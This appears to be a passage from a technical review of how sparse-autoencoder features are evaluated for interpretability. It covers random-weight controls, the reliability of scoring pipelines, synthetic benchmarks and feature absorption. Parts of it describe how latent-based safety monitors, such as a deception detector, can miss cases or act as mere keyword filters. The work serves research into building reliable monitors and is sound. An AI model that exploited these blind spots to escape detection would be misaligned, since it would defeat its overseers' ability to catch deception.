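A high score shows that the latent follows a pattern in text that one model can describe and another can recognise, but not that the network uses the pattern. The two models are given only text and where the latent fires, so a latent that fires on the word "the" can score almost perfectly even if it plays no part in the network's computation.

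A description can also be too broad and still score well. Suppose a latent fires only on the word "dosage", but its description is "medical text". If 2% of random sequences are medical, the judge correctly labels all 50 sequences where the latent fires and about 49 of the 50 others, for a score of 0.99. An operator relying on this description would expect alerts on all medical text but get them only where "dosage" appears. A low score is also ambiguous, because either the latent or its description could be at fault. The intruder test avoids this ambiguity.

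### SAEs with random parts

If these scores depend on learned features, an SAE that can't fully learn them should do much worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three baselines. The *frozen decoder* keeps its random starting directions while the encoder learns as usual. The *soft-frozen decoder* can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, a limit enforced after every training step. The *frozen encoder* keeps its random weights, so the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

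They trained all the SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Besides interpretability, they measured how well the SAEs performed on sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing finds the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then measures how accurately that latent alone classifies new texts. In causal editing, they replaced some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", for example, to check whether the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

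The table gives the results at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens, here 160 per token on average:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

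The fully trained SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.90, and the soft-frozen decoder scored nearly as high (0.87 in the paper's summary, 0.88 in its detailed results). The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The summary also gives baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE on both. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The differences are often small, but across both models and all three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The researchers ran the interpretability test only once for each SAE.

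Some editing results are less informative than they look, because the editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so its average should be about 0.5. One baseline on Llama-3-8B apparently failed to train, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, while the fully trained SAE of that type scored only 0.527. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so the baselines match the trained SAEs there mainly because none of them edits well. At layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.73, but the frozen decoder scored only 0.55.

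### What the baselines can still learn

Both decoder baselines train the encoder normally. A latent's description depends only on when it fires, which the encoder determines, so a latent with a random decoder direction can still get a good description. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the encoder learns to select a few useful directions from a large random supply, though they don't claim to have confirmed this. The frozen-encoder baseline is a better test of whether random firing patterns can look interpretable, and its scores fell sharply.

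Still, nearly a third of its latents scored above 0.7. The size of the dictionary may be one reason. In the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma-2-2B activation, the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given concept has a cosine similarity of about 0.09. If activations varied in only 50 dimensions, that similarity would be about 0.55. Real activations are probably somewhere in between. Sparse probing benefits especially from a large dictionary because it uses labels to find the best latent.

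The random directions can also contain information about the data. For the frozen decoder in the table, the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. When they drew directions uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and probing accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67.

The soft-frozen decoder can learn more than its name suggests. If $r$ is a latent's random start and $u$ is any perpendicular direction of length one, the limit allows

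$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

The latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature unrelated to its starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that an arbitrary feature lies within the allowed region around any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than $10^{-315}$. Their calculation rules out close alignment with the feature, but the latent can still tilt substantially towards it.

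A stricter limit of 0.95 gives better evidence for their argument, because a latent can then reach a similarity of only 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Probing accuracy fell slightly, from 0.659 to 0.637, and the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. These two scores therefore depend only weakly on how far the decoder can move.

Comparing latents across seeds would probably distinguish the soft-frozen decoder from a trained one. Two latents from different seeds that both tilt as far as possible towards the same feature have a similarity of about $0.6^2 = 0.36$, because their random starts are nearly perpendicular. That is well below 0.7, the similarity that most studies require for a match and that many fully trained latents reach. Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions stay fairly close to their starts for the first tenth of training, but the matches between seeds suggest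 that many move much farther later.

### Language models with random weights

Another control keeps the SAE's training unchanged and randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the trained token embeddings. They also tested the models with their weights from before training. In a further control, they used a trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

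They trained an SAE on each version and scored 100 latents per SAE, mainly by fuzzing. On Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The smallest models showed a wider gap between trained and random versions. Gerasimov and colleagues got a similar result with a random GPT-2 as a control.

A random network can pass on structure that was already in the text. Suppose an input is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. After multiplication by a random matrix $W$, it becomes

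$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. An SAE may therefore recover real features of the text from an untrained network. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and their toy experiments suggest that random networks may also make activations sparser.

The examples they give from random networks mostly fire on a single token, such as "small", "tasks" or "trainers". To measure this, they used the entropy of a latent's activation over tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy in bits is

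$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if the latents become more abstract. In random models it stayed low, and the latents that did fire on many tokens tended to get poor scores. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and high scores.

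A latent that fires on one token will get an excellent interpretability score, but in a monitor it works like a keyword filter. Selecting the highest-scoring latents could therefore fill the monitor with latents of this kind.

### Replies to the two studies

The usual reply to Heap and colleagues is that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, so the similar scores reveal a weakness in the scoring method more than in SAEs. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the scoring pipeline partly explained them. Heap and colleagues largely agree. Their entropy results are evidence that SAEs do learn something from trained models, and they don't claim otherwise. They also note that an earlier study found much better interpretability scores for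 a trained one-layer model than for a random one, and that another found SAEs considerably better at recovering chess positions from trained models than from random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also present their results as a criticism of current tests rather than a verdict against SAEs. Other tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one that uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". When researchers edited a few features to control this prediction, a dictionary with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries.

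*SAE-Audit* (2026) compared a trained SAE with random directions, keeping the 24 largest activations per token for both. The random directions also had random firing patterns, as with the frozen encoder. The trained features did better overall in tests of whether their names fitted them. In one test, a language model wrote five passages from a feature's name, and the researchers checked whether the feature was more active on them than on passages written from other names. A name that is too broad is less likely to pass this test. If a feature that fires on the word "dosage" were named "medicine", many of the passages written from its name would not contain that word.

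These replies weaken the claim that trained latents are no better than random ones, but they don't show that the interpretability score can distinguish the two.

### How much the pipeline matters

The score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the latent. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

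$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's scores when the pipeline changes. An ICC near 1 means the latents keep their relative scores, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M. Purity measures whether a latent's strongest activations are limited to the described concept.

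| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Results on the larger Apertus-8B were broadly similar. A low ICC across text collections may be partly legitimate, since a latent can be specific to computer code, for example. But drawing different examples from the same collection shouldn't change which latents score highest. For every score except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring latents from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as expected by chance, which with 250 latents is an average of 0.4 shared latents out of ten.

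If all the latents are about equally interpretable, the ICC can be low even when scores change only a little. That would be reassuring about the dictionary as a whole, but the scores still wouldn't help anyone choose between latents.

Average scores are much steadier. Across four text collections, the average detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one SAE five times with different seeds and estimated that two average scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The gap of 0.02 to 0.03 between the trained SAE and the soft-frozen decoder is only slightly larger. Chanin also compared four variants of one SAE design, with three training seeds each, and found that they differed in interpretability by less than the noise from seeds and training checkpoints.

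Heap and colleagues relied mostly on fuzzing, the least reliable score overall in the tests by van der Ben and colleagues. This makes the scores of individual latents harder to trust, but it probably doesn't undermine Heap and colleagues' main result, because they compared averages and got similar results with detection.

### The same meaning in another script

Descriptions can also fail on text unlike the examples they came from. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one to the other exactly, so a sentence can change script without changing language, wording or meaning.

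Karne used 300 sentences and SAEs for Gemma-3-27B to compare which latents fired at the end of each sentence. The overlap between two sentences is the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. It averaged 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts, 0.63 between an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian in the same script. If each sentence activates 15 latents, that is about 13, 12 and 10 shared latents. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase still had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences, so some latents seem to respond to meaning across languages.

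The next test used latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose published descriptions referred to content. These latents failed to fire on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. They also failed to fire on the version in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as on the one in Latin script.

The fourfold difference probably overstates the problem, as Karne acknowledges, because the test selected latents for firing on English and Russian. The difference between the Serbian scripts isn't inflated this way, since neither script was used in the selection. Karne also checked only the last token, so the test would miss a latent that fired earlier in the sentence. Even so, the descriptions didn't indicate where they would fail. If most test sequences are in English, a latent described as detecting deception could get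 a high score and still miss deception in Serbian.

### A weak link with steering

A useful score should also predict whether latents work in practice. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared each SAE's average interpretability score with how well its latents steered the model. A language-model judge rated whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

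Kendall's tau between the SAEs' rankings by interpretability and by steering was about 0.30. Tau is the share of SAE pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, 0.30 means that the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in 65% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. Keeping only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token improved steering a lot, but the correlation fell to about zero.

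This is only indirect evidence about monitors. A latent can detect a concept well without being able to steer the model towards it, as with the protein direction that detected strands but couldn't produce them. The study also compared averages for whole SAEs, not individual latents.

### Measuring the margin over a control

The informative part of a score is its margin over a null control. The trained SAE's interpretability score of 0.90 is 0.40 above guessing but only 0.02 or 0.03 above the soft-frozen decoder's. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* likewise reports that SAEs from different seeds have a similarity of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. On a small model trained to do arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, when the similarity was still no better than random.

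What a margin means depends on how much the control can still learn. A large margin over a random language model is evidence that the latents reflect something the model learned. A small margin over the soft-frozen decoder is weaker evidence against an SAE, because that control can learn a lot. A margin is only meaningful if both scores come from the same pipeline, with the same texts and judge. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the controls with the same data and settings, using several seeds where possible, and reading the margin separately for each measure.

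Controls can also reveal that a detector works for a different reason than its developers thought. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), researchers used SAE latents to detect changes that fine-tuning had made to a model. They then replaced the SAE with 32,768 random directions, and the detection still worked. They concluded that the detector's success was not evidence about the SAE's features, and that the detector doesn't need a trained SAE. They tried only one random dictionary.

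*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal version of this check: run the same analysis on networks with random weights, and test whether the trained network's result is distinguishable from theirs. For classifiers trained on activations, this removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

An average margin isn't enough for choosing individual latents. Raising the score a latent needs to be included in the monitor may not help either, since single-token latents can get the highest scores even in a random network. Comparing each latent with control latents of similar entropy would be better, so that a latent that fires on many different words isn't judged against keyword detectors.

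Even a test that rejects every control can accept poor latents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a rule that accepts a latent if some next token is more than four times as common as usual where the latent fires. All 16 null features failed, including random directions and noisy copies of real latents. But not all of the 405 accepted latents that the researchers could compare with matched controls had a specific effect on the model's prediction of that token. The null features were also fairly easy to reject, because even the noisy copies had lost most of the original latents' association with a token.

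## Proxy scores tested on synthetic data with known features

A null control can show that a score is too easy to pass, but not which of two trained SAEs better captures the model's true features. Because a real model's features are unknown, researchers build artificial activations from features they choose themselves, then check whether the SAEs that recover those features score better on the usual metrics.

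### Building activations from a known list

The list contains $m$ directions $f_1,\dots,f_m$, usually random ones of length one. For each activation, a random draw decides which features are present and how strong each one is:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is the feature's strength. The SAE trains on millions of these sums but never receives the list.

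After training, researchers can compare the decoder directions with the true ones, using either nearest-neighbour or one-to-one matching (GT-MCC). They can also pair each latent with its best-matching feature and use an F1 score to measure how well the latent's firing detects that feature (GT-F1). Suppose a feature is present in 100 of 10,000 activations, and a latent with exactly the right direction fires on those 100 and on 300 others. The directions match perfectly, but precision is only 25% and F1 is 0.4. A monitor relies only on when a latent fires, so F1 is usually more relevant to it.

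### High explained variance, few true features

Explained variance is the usual measure of reconstruction, and it doesn't require knowing the features:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs with a high proxy score have found the true features. They generated activations from 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present in each activation. To match this data, they gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. They counted a latent as a close match to a feature if the cosine similarity between their directions was above 0.8. The closest of 3,200 random directions would typically reach only about 0.35.

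When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found 3, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the full set.

The researchers then used more realistic, long-tailed frequencies, with the most common features present in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

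Reconstruction favours common features because the error is an average over activations. Leaving out feature $i$ adds error roughly proportional to $p_i$. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all firings, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An SAE could therefore miss 1,600 features and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance.

Frequency can't explain the failures when all features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it uses exactly 20 latents for every activation, while the other designs have softer limits that allow more alternative solutions. They also argue that TopK's advantage doesn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B, because SAEs with frozen random parts did nearly as well there as trained TopK SAEs. But that comparison used proxy scores, so it doesn't show how many of Gemma's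 features the trained SAEs found.

The experiment may also be harder than the real task. Its 32 features per dimension match the ratio of latents to dimensions in common SAEs, but overlap between random directions depends much more on the number of dimensions than on this ratio. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, a feature's nearest neighbour has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.37. With 73,728 features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.09. Still, TopK's 99.9% shows that the equal-frequency task was solvable, and the other designs' failures could not be detected from their explained variance.

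### A larger benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. The typical similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 0.15. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a billion features would produce about the same similarity in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Some features tend to occur together. Two thirds of the features form trees of parents and children, and children of the same parent exclude each other, as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. The standard test uses SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because real models probably also have more features than any SAE has latents.

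Matryoshka SAEs recovered the known features best, judged by both the latents' directions and when they fired, even though they reconstructed activations poorly. They are trained to reconstruct each activation from the first 128 latents alone, then from the first 512, and so on, which encourages the early latents to represent general concepts. Their highest F1 was about 0.88, while probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.97.

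Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time picking the latent that best fits what remains after subtracting the contributions of those already chosen. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though it recovered the features less well.

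A calculation with 4,096 latents pointing in random directions, unrelated to the features, shows how this can happen. In 256 dimensions, the best latent accounts for about 5% of an activation's squared length, and 25 rounds of choosing the best latent and subtracting its contribution account for about 70%. In 1,536 dimensions, 25 rounds account for only about 18%. The procedure can therefore explain variance through chance overlaps, which are more common when many latents share few dimensions. Someone choosing among the five designs by explained variance would pick Matching Pursuit and get poor features.

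The ranking of designs also depends on the training settings and the measure. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark with their own settings, TopK recovered the features best and Matryoshka worst. The benchmark's developers had left TopK out of their main comparison. Both groups found that explained variance was a poor guide to recovery, but their results don't support recommending one design in general.

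### Scores that use labelled tasks

Poor results for reconstruction are one reason to test SAEs on practical tasks. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected several such tests and became the standard benchmark. Three of them use labelled texts, such as biographies marked with a person's profession and gender. These labels describe the texts but don't show which features the language model uses or whether a latent matches one.

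One of the three is sparse probing, which can use several latents together as well as a single one.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, researchers train it to tell professors from nurses on data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so it partly relies on gender. They then remove the latents most associated with gender and test the classifier on balanced data:

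$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

$A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80 and $A_{\text{best}}$ is 0.95, the score is 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. Researchers remove the latents most important for one class and measure how much more accuracy its classifier loses than the others do. If accuracy falls by 0.20 for nurses and by an average of 0.05 for the other professions, the score is 0.15.

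High scores on these tests should mean that the SAE has separated concepts from one another. The tests use labels, so they have more information than the label-free criteria in earlier sections. If they still fail to identify the better SAEs, then using labels of some kind is not enough to make a score reliable.

### An audit with a perfect SAE

Chanin rebuilt the three tests for the synthetic activations of *SynthSAEBench*. The audit covered 35 trained SAEs (five designs at seven sparsity levels each), a perfect oracle and three degraded controls. The oracle's 4,096 latents have the directions and values of the 4,096 most common features. Two of the controls have random weights, and the third has its decoder directions shuffled among the latents.

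The labels in the artificial tasks show whether a particular feature, or a combination of two or three, is present. Some tasks use rarer features outside the first 4,096 as a negative control, since the SAEs are not expected to have latents for them.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and GT-MCC over the 35 trained SAEs. The small, medium and large settings are 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 removed latents for the other two scores.

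| Score | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single common features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (negative control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked the quality of the directions fairly well. Its correlation with GT-F1 was weaker, and at the large setting it was −0.22 for single features. One reason is that the classifier can learn its own threshold and so ignore a latent's weak, incorrect firings. A monitor with a well-chosen threshold could ignore them too, so this matters less than it may seem. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This is a bigger problem for choosing among good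 SAEs.

At its standard setting, which removes 10 latents, TPP had a correlation of about zero with GT-MCC and −0.69 with GT-F1, so SAEs whose latents fired more accurately tended to score lower on TPP. At every setting, TPP tracked GT-MCC better on the rare features than on the common ones the SAEs should have learned.

SCR also removes 10 latents by default. Its correlation at this setting was 0.65, but the perfect oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, so someone choosing by SCR would have passed over the best candidate. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to score worse. The audit doesn't establish why, but the oracle may need only one or two latents for the unwanted feature, in which case the other latents removed from it would be useful ones.

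The results were almost reversed when Chanin damaged a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B by shuffling its decoder directions. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, while sparse probing stayed at 0.86 because it doesn't use the decoder. TPP and SCR therefore detected severe damage that sparse probing missed, although they were poor at ranking reasonable trained SAEs and sparse probing ranked those better. Missing decoder damage doesn't matter for a monitor that only reads latents, but it does matter for steering, which uses the decoder directions.

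### Repeatable scores that measure the wrong thing

Repeating an evaluation shows how much chance affects the score, but not what the score measures. For example, we could score an SAE by counting the latents whose decoder direction has a positive first entry. This score would be repeatable and good at distinguishing between SAEs, but unrelated to whether an SAE has found any features.

SCR has a similar but less obvious problem. Across Chanin's five evaluations of one real SAE, SCR with 500 removed latents varied by about 6% of its average. More runs would reduce this noise but wouldn't fix SCR's negative correlation with quality, and the worse SAE might score higher more consistently.

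Chanin also tracked scores while SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a test that doesn't require known features. With 50 or more latents removed, TPP fell as training continued for all four SAEs in the main comparison. With 10 removed, SCR fell for two of the four. If these scores were accurate, training would have made the SAEs worse. Chanin treats such a decline as a clear sign that the score is bad. That inference is usually reasonable, but it assumes that training brings an SAE closer to the true features.

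### When training moves away from the true features

That assumption can fail if an SAE has too few active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives an example with two perpendicular features of equal strength. The first occurs alone in 40% of activations, both occur together in 40%, and neither occurs in the remaining 20%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time.

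If each latent matches one feature, the SAE loses a whole feature whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.4. Now mix the first latent's direction, using the two features in proportions of 0.6 and 0.4. The error is 0.308 when the first feature occurs alone and 0.077 when both occur, so the average is

$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154$$

The wrong latent reconstructs the activations much better. Using one latent for the first feature and the other for an equal mixture of both reduces the error to zero, although no latent represents the second feature on its own.

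In a larger experiment, 50 features occurred in correlated patterns, with 11 present on average. SAEs with 11 active latents learned the features exactly. With only 5 active latents, every latent became a mixture of features. The squared error of this SAE was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with the true directions and the same limit. With 18 active latents, some latents were wrong but many were correct.

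A latent mixes in a positive amount of features that correlate positively with its own, and a negative amount of features that correlate negatively. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Because the correlations come from the data, different seeds would probably produce similar mixtures, so checking whether runs agree might not reveal the problem.

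They also started an SAE at the true solution with slightly too few active latents, and training moved it away from that solution. A proof for SAEs without bias terms (the added constants) supports this result by showing that the true solution is not even a local minimum of the error when some activations contain more features than the SAE can use. The proof implies that even independent features should mix, but uncorrelated features didn't mix in their experiments. The bias terms in the trained SAEs may explain the difference.

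### A label-free check on sparsity

To find a suitable number of active latents without labels, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how much the decoder directions overlap. For $h$ latents with decoder directions $d_i$, they average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Latents that contain some of the same extra feature point in slightly more similar directions. For example, two otherwise perpendicular latents that each have a similarity of 0.3 to that feature have a similarity of 0.09 to each other. The user trains SAEs at a range of sparsity levels and looks for the lowest $c_{dec}$. On the artificial data with 50 features, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the correct sparsity level of 11.

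The researchers then tried the method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and checked it with sparse probing on more than 100 labelled tasks. Probing worked best with about 200 active latents, just above the level where $c_{dec}$ began to rise sharply. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100. However, the $c_{dec}$ curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range, and its lowest point wasn't where probing worked best. The researchers therefore recommend the measure mainly for ruling out numbers of active latents that are clearly wrong, especially ones that are too low.

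A low $c_{dec}$ is not evidence that an SAE has learned anything. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017, so an untrained decoder would also have a very low $c_{dec}$. The score can also be low when a single latent merges two features, because that latent needn't overlap with any others. It is most useful for comparing trained SAEs of the same design and size.

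### From artificial to real activations

*SynthSAEBench* describes its results as a lower-bound test. Its features are linear directions, as SAE methods assume, so an SAE design that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a real model. A design that passes could still fail on a real model if some real features are not single directions, or if they depend on each other in ways nobody has thought to simulate. Developers also have to guess how many features to simulate and how strongly to correlate them, because nobody knows these values for a real model.

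Changing the artificial data can change which scores look reliable. Chanin repeated the audit on three altered versions of the data, changing how often features occur or how much their strength varies. For SCR at its standard setting, the correlation with GT-MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. These correlations are imprecise because each version had only five trained SAEs, but they are a good reason not to treat any one correlation as a property of the score.

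*SynthSAEBench* argues that its benchmark is realistic because it reproduces patterns seen on language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs do well on both the benchmark and language models despite reconstructing activations less accurately. But part of the language-model evidence is Karvonen and colleagues' finding that Matryoshka SAEs did best on TPP and SCR. The benchmark later helped to discredit these two scores, and Chanin now advises against them. Karvonen and colleagues' sparse probing results, where Matryoshka SAEs were close to the best, are better support.

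The audit also compares whole SAEs, so even a score that passes it may not help choose latents within a single SAE. Nobody can test automatic interpretability scores this way, because artificial activations don't come with text for a language model to read.

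## Features that fire correctly but miss many cases

A latent can fire only on examples of a concept and still miss most of them. Suppose 200 of 100,000 messages are deceptive, and a latent fires on 40 of the deceptive messages and on nothing else. Its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.2.

An explanation score hardly reflects these missed cases. The latent doesn't fire on 99,960 messages, 160 of which are deceptive, so a random sample of 50 contains 0.08 missed cases on average. If the description is "deceptive messages" and the judge makes no mistakes, the 92% of samples with no missed case score exactly 1. The average score over many samples, each with all 40 firing messages and 50 random others, is 0.999. A latent that fired on all 200 deceptive messages would score 1, and no realistic test could detect the difference.

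Most other label-free scores don't detect missed cases either. Stability depends on decoder directions, and the intruder test uses only one passage on which the latent doesn't fire. Missed messages don't affect explained variance as long as other latents reconstruct them.

Lowering the monitor's threshold doesn't help, because the latent's value is exactly zero on both the 160 missed messages and the 99,800 honest ones. The area under the curve is therefore only 0.6. A reviewer looking for the missed cases by hand would have to read about 625 unflagged messages to find each one.

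### How a specific latent takes over part of a general one

One known cause of such gaps is feature absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered it in *A is for Absorption* with a spelling task. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of single words, a task where the correct label is known for every word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activation's entries) and found the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

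None of the SAEs had letter latents that matched the probes' F1 score. The sparsest SAEs tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, and the least sparse ones had the opposite problem.

One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the first latent normally does. Setting the "short" latent to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the answer S. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, setting it to zero had no significant effect. The "short"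 latent had absorbed part of the "starts with S" feature.

Chanin and colleagues proved that the training loss rewards this. Let $g$ be the direction of a general feature and $s$ the direction of a specific one that never occurs without it. Both have length one, and they are perpendicular. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, an SAE can use the latents

$$z_1 = \max\big(0,\,(g-\delta s)\cdot x\big), \qquad z_2 = \max\big(0,\,s\cdot x\big)$$

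with decoder directions $d_1 = g$ and $d_2 = s + \delta g$. When only the general feature is present, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, and the reconstruction is $g$. When both are present, $z_1 = 1-\delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s + \delta g) = g + s$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the sum of the two latents falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises. At $\delta = 1$, the general latent never fires when the specific feature is present.

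If the general feature occurs alone in 20% of inputs and together with the specific one in 5%, full absorption lowers the average penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. Developers usually fix the length of the decoder directions at one, which means the specific latent has to fire more strongly and the penalty falls only to 0.27. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of their $k$ active latents for something else.

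The proof doesn't show that training reaches this solution, but training did reach it in a small artificial test. With four independent features and four latents, the SAE recovered every feature. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing on examples that also had the specific one. Absorption was only partial when the general feature varied in strength. In one example with both features present, the general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.

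This argument doesn't depend on the seed, so retraining with a different one shouldn't remove the problem. Comparing runs may not reveal it either. The general latent's decoder direction is $g$ for every value of $\delta$, so the direction can match perfectly across runs, and even match the true feature, when the latent misses many cases. The misses come from the encoder, which most stability measures ignore.

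A monitor that uses a general deception latent might miss false claims about test results because a more specific latent has absorbed them. Absorption reduces the loss in proportion to how often the specific feature occurs, so absorbing the most common kinds of deception could reduce it most. An operator could add the specific latents to the monitor, but would first have to find them.

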